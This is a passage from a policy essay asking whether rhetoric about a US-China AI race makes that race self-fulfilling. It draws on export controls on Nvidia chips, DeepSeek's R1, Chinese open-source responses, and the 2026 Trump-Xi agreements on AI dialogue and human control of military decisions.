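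The word "race" may itself do some harm, because it covers too much. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general technology with many uses, though they accept that military AI could become one. The security dilemma applies fully only where one country's gain makes the other less safe. Americans lose nothing when a Chinese hospital reads scans more accurately, but an official who sees every Chinese advance as part of a race will treat it as bad news.

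Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared what the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. In their account, belief in a race might sustain itself because officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real.

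Their clearest example is the Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its R1 model. Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance so that it could be sold in China under American export controls. A House committee treated DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media treated it as proof that the blockade had failed and that Chinese companies should innovate on their own. A failure would have fitted both accounts just as well, so neither government was likely to learn from R1 that it should change course.

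Both governments also continued to believe that computing power was important. American officials concluded that they should build data centres faster, although R1 had apparently needed far less computing power than American models, which might have been a reason to build fewer.

Ordinary users seem to have been less impressed by the race. Reddit users connected the chip with the share price of Nvidia, which had just lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

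Liu and Widder make a good case that officials in both countries fit new evidence into old stories. But they compare texts, so they can't show how much less Washington would have spent or restricted without talk of a race. They also offer little evidence that American rhetoric frightened anyone in Beijing. The Chinese reports they quote complain about chip controls and celebrate a victory over them.

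Rendall and colleagues don't think the process is complete. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. Their warning is about the future, so the absence of a Chinese crash programme today doesn't count against it.

### How China responded to chip controls

Chinese reactions to American policy are easier to measure than reactions to American speeches. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) used policy documents, published papers, patents and activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies developers make of other people's projects to work on.

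Forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week around major American policy announcements, compared with 0.012 for American-linked projects. The difference was largest when the United States restricted access to advanced chips. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics that matter more to people with few chips, such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

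The increase is about twelve times the American one but small in absolute terms, roughly one additional copy of each project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues present it as an association. Other things happened at the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT the month after the first big chip controls. Comparing the two countries removes some of that problem, since ChatGPT excited programmers in both, though perhaps not equally.

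If the controls did cause the shift, China responded to pressure without copying the American race. Its developers made more use of open models and learned to manage with less computing power. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 called for open-source work across borders and lower barriers to using AI. Whether or not Beijing intended it as an answer to the White House's plan for "Winning the Race", it took a different approach.

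This makes China's openness weaker evidence that Beijing isn't seeking a decisive lead. If Beijing allows that openness partly because American controls made foreign technology unreliable, the openness could end when Chinese chips improve.

Both countries had policies that favoured open-source AI before the October 2022 controls, and China had made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. The controls probably strengthened an existing Chinese policy.

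Relaxing an export control has not simply reversed its effect. The United States now licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that there have been few orders because China is trying to build its own chips. He thinks China is probably many years behind. American restrictions have had a lasting effect if Chinese buyers fear that Washington will cut them off again, but they made little difference if Beijing wants a domestic industry whatever Washington does.

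### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Cooperation between the US and China in 2026 suggests that talk of a race does not reliably damage relations. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times by the end of November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December.

At the Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that Trump had been saying that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major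 breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from growing.

Bessent has argued for both sides of the policy. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

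In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent returned home saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

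The meetings count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, because harsh language about a race did not stop the two governments from starting a dialogue. Chinese leaders may discount what American politicians say, just as many Americans discount what Chinese officials say. Supporters of deterrence can even claim some credit for the talks, since American pressure may have been one reason Xi wanted them. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the Beijing meeting in May that China was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls.

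But these agreements required little of either side. Nobody promised to train smaller models, delay a release or accept inspectors. Both governments already have good reasons to keep people in charge of their weapons, so that agreement resembles the first game, in which each side does best if both hold back. It doesn't show that they could agree on matters where one side could gain by cheating.

Small agreements can still be useful. Jervis recommended dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other keeps its word and loses little if it doesn't. The incident channel would work this way if one government reported an embarrassing failure and the other did not exploit it, but they would learn nothing about each other from the channel if neither ever reported anything.

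### Words, chip controls and profits

American companies would compete fiercely even if nobody mentioned China. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues gives a rough idea of how much risk a foreign competitor might add. With six teams, an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, as if China had dropped out, it is still 60 percent. But the model assumes that every team feels the same enmity toward every other. Talk about China may matter more by making companies and officials tolerate risks that they would not accept to beat Google.

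Apart from national security, companies also have a commercial reason to hurry, since the one that releases the best model wins customers and investors. To estimate the effect of talk about China, one would have to know which permits, contracts or exemptions the government would have refused without it.

Chip controls are an action, so Chinese leaders would have reason to respond to them even if Washington announced them politely. But talk of a race helped to bring them about. Eric Schmidt's commission, for example, combined its warning about China with a call for tighter controls. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States had a 60 percent chance of adopting the controls without talk of a race and a 90 percent chance with it. The talk would account for a third of the controls' expected effect. The rest would come from other motives, such as keeping chips out of Chinese weapons.

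Merton's essay suggests how to look for better evidence. White trade unionists in the United States once justified excluding Black workers by saying that they broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them. He could tell cause from effect because some unions had changed their policy. A comparable test for AI would track what Chinese laboratories and officials do after Washington loosens or tightens a particular restriction, and separately what they do after American leaders change only their language. The slow sales of the H200 are one such observation, but they concern chips, not the pursuit of AGI.

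Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to withhold their best models. This could be an early sign of the response that critics fear, or the companies may simply want to charge for the models. A government order to stop publishing models would be harder to explain commercially. If Beijing gives such an order, Americans who have long described a race will say that it proves them right. To judge whether talk of a race contributed to the order, historians will need to know when Chinese leaders began to consider it and which American speeches and restrictions they knew of at the time.
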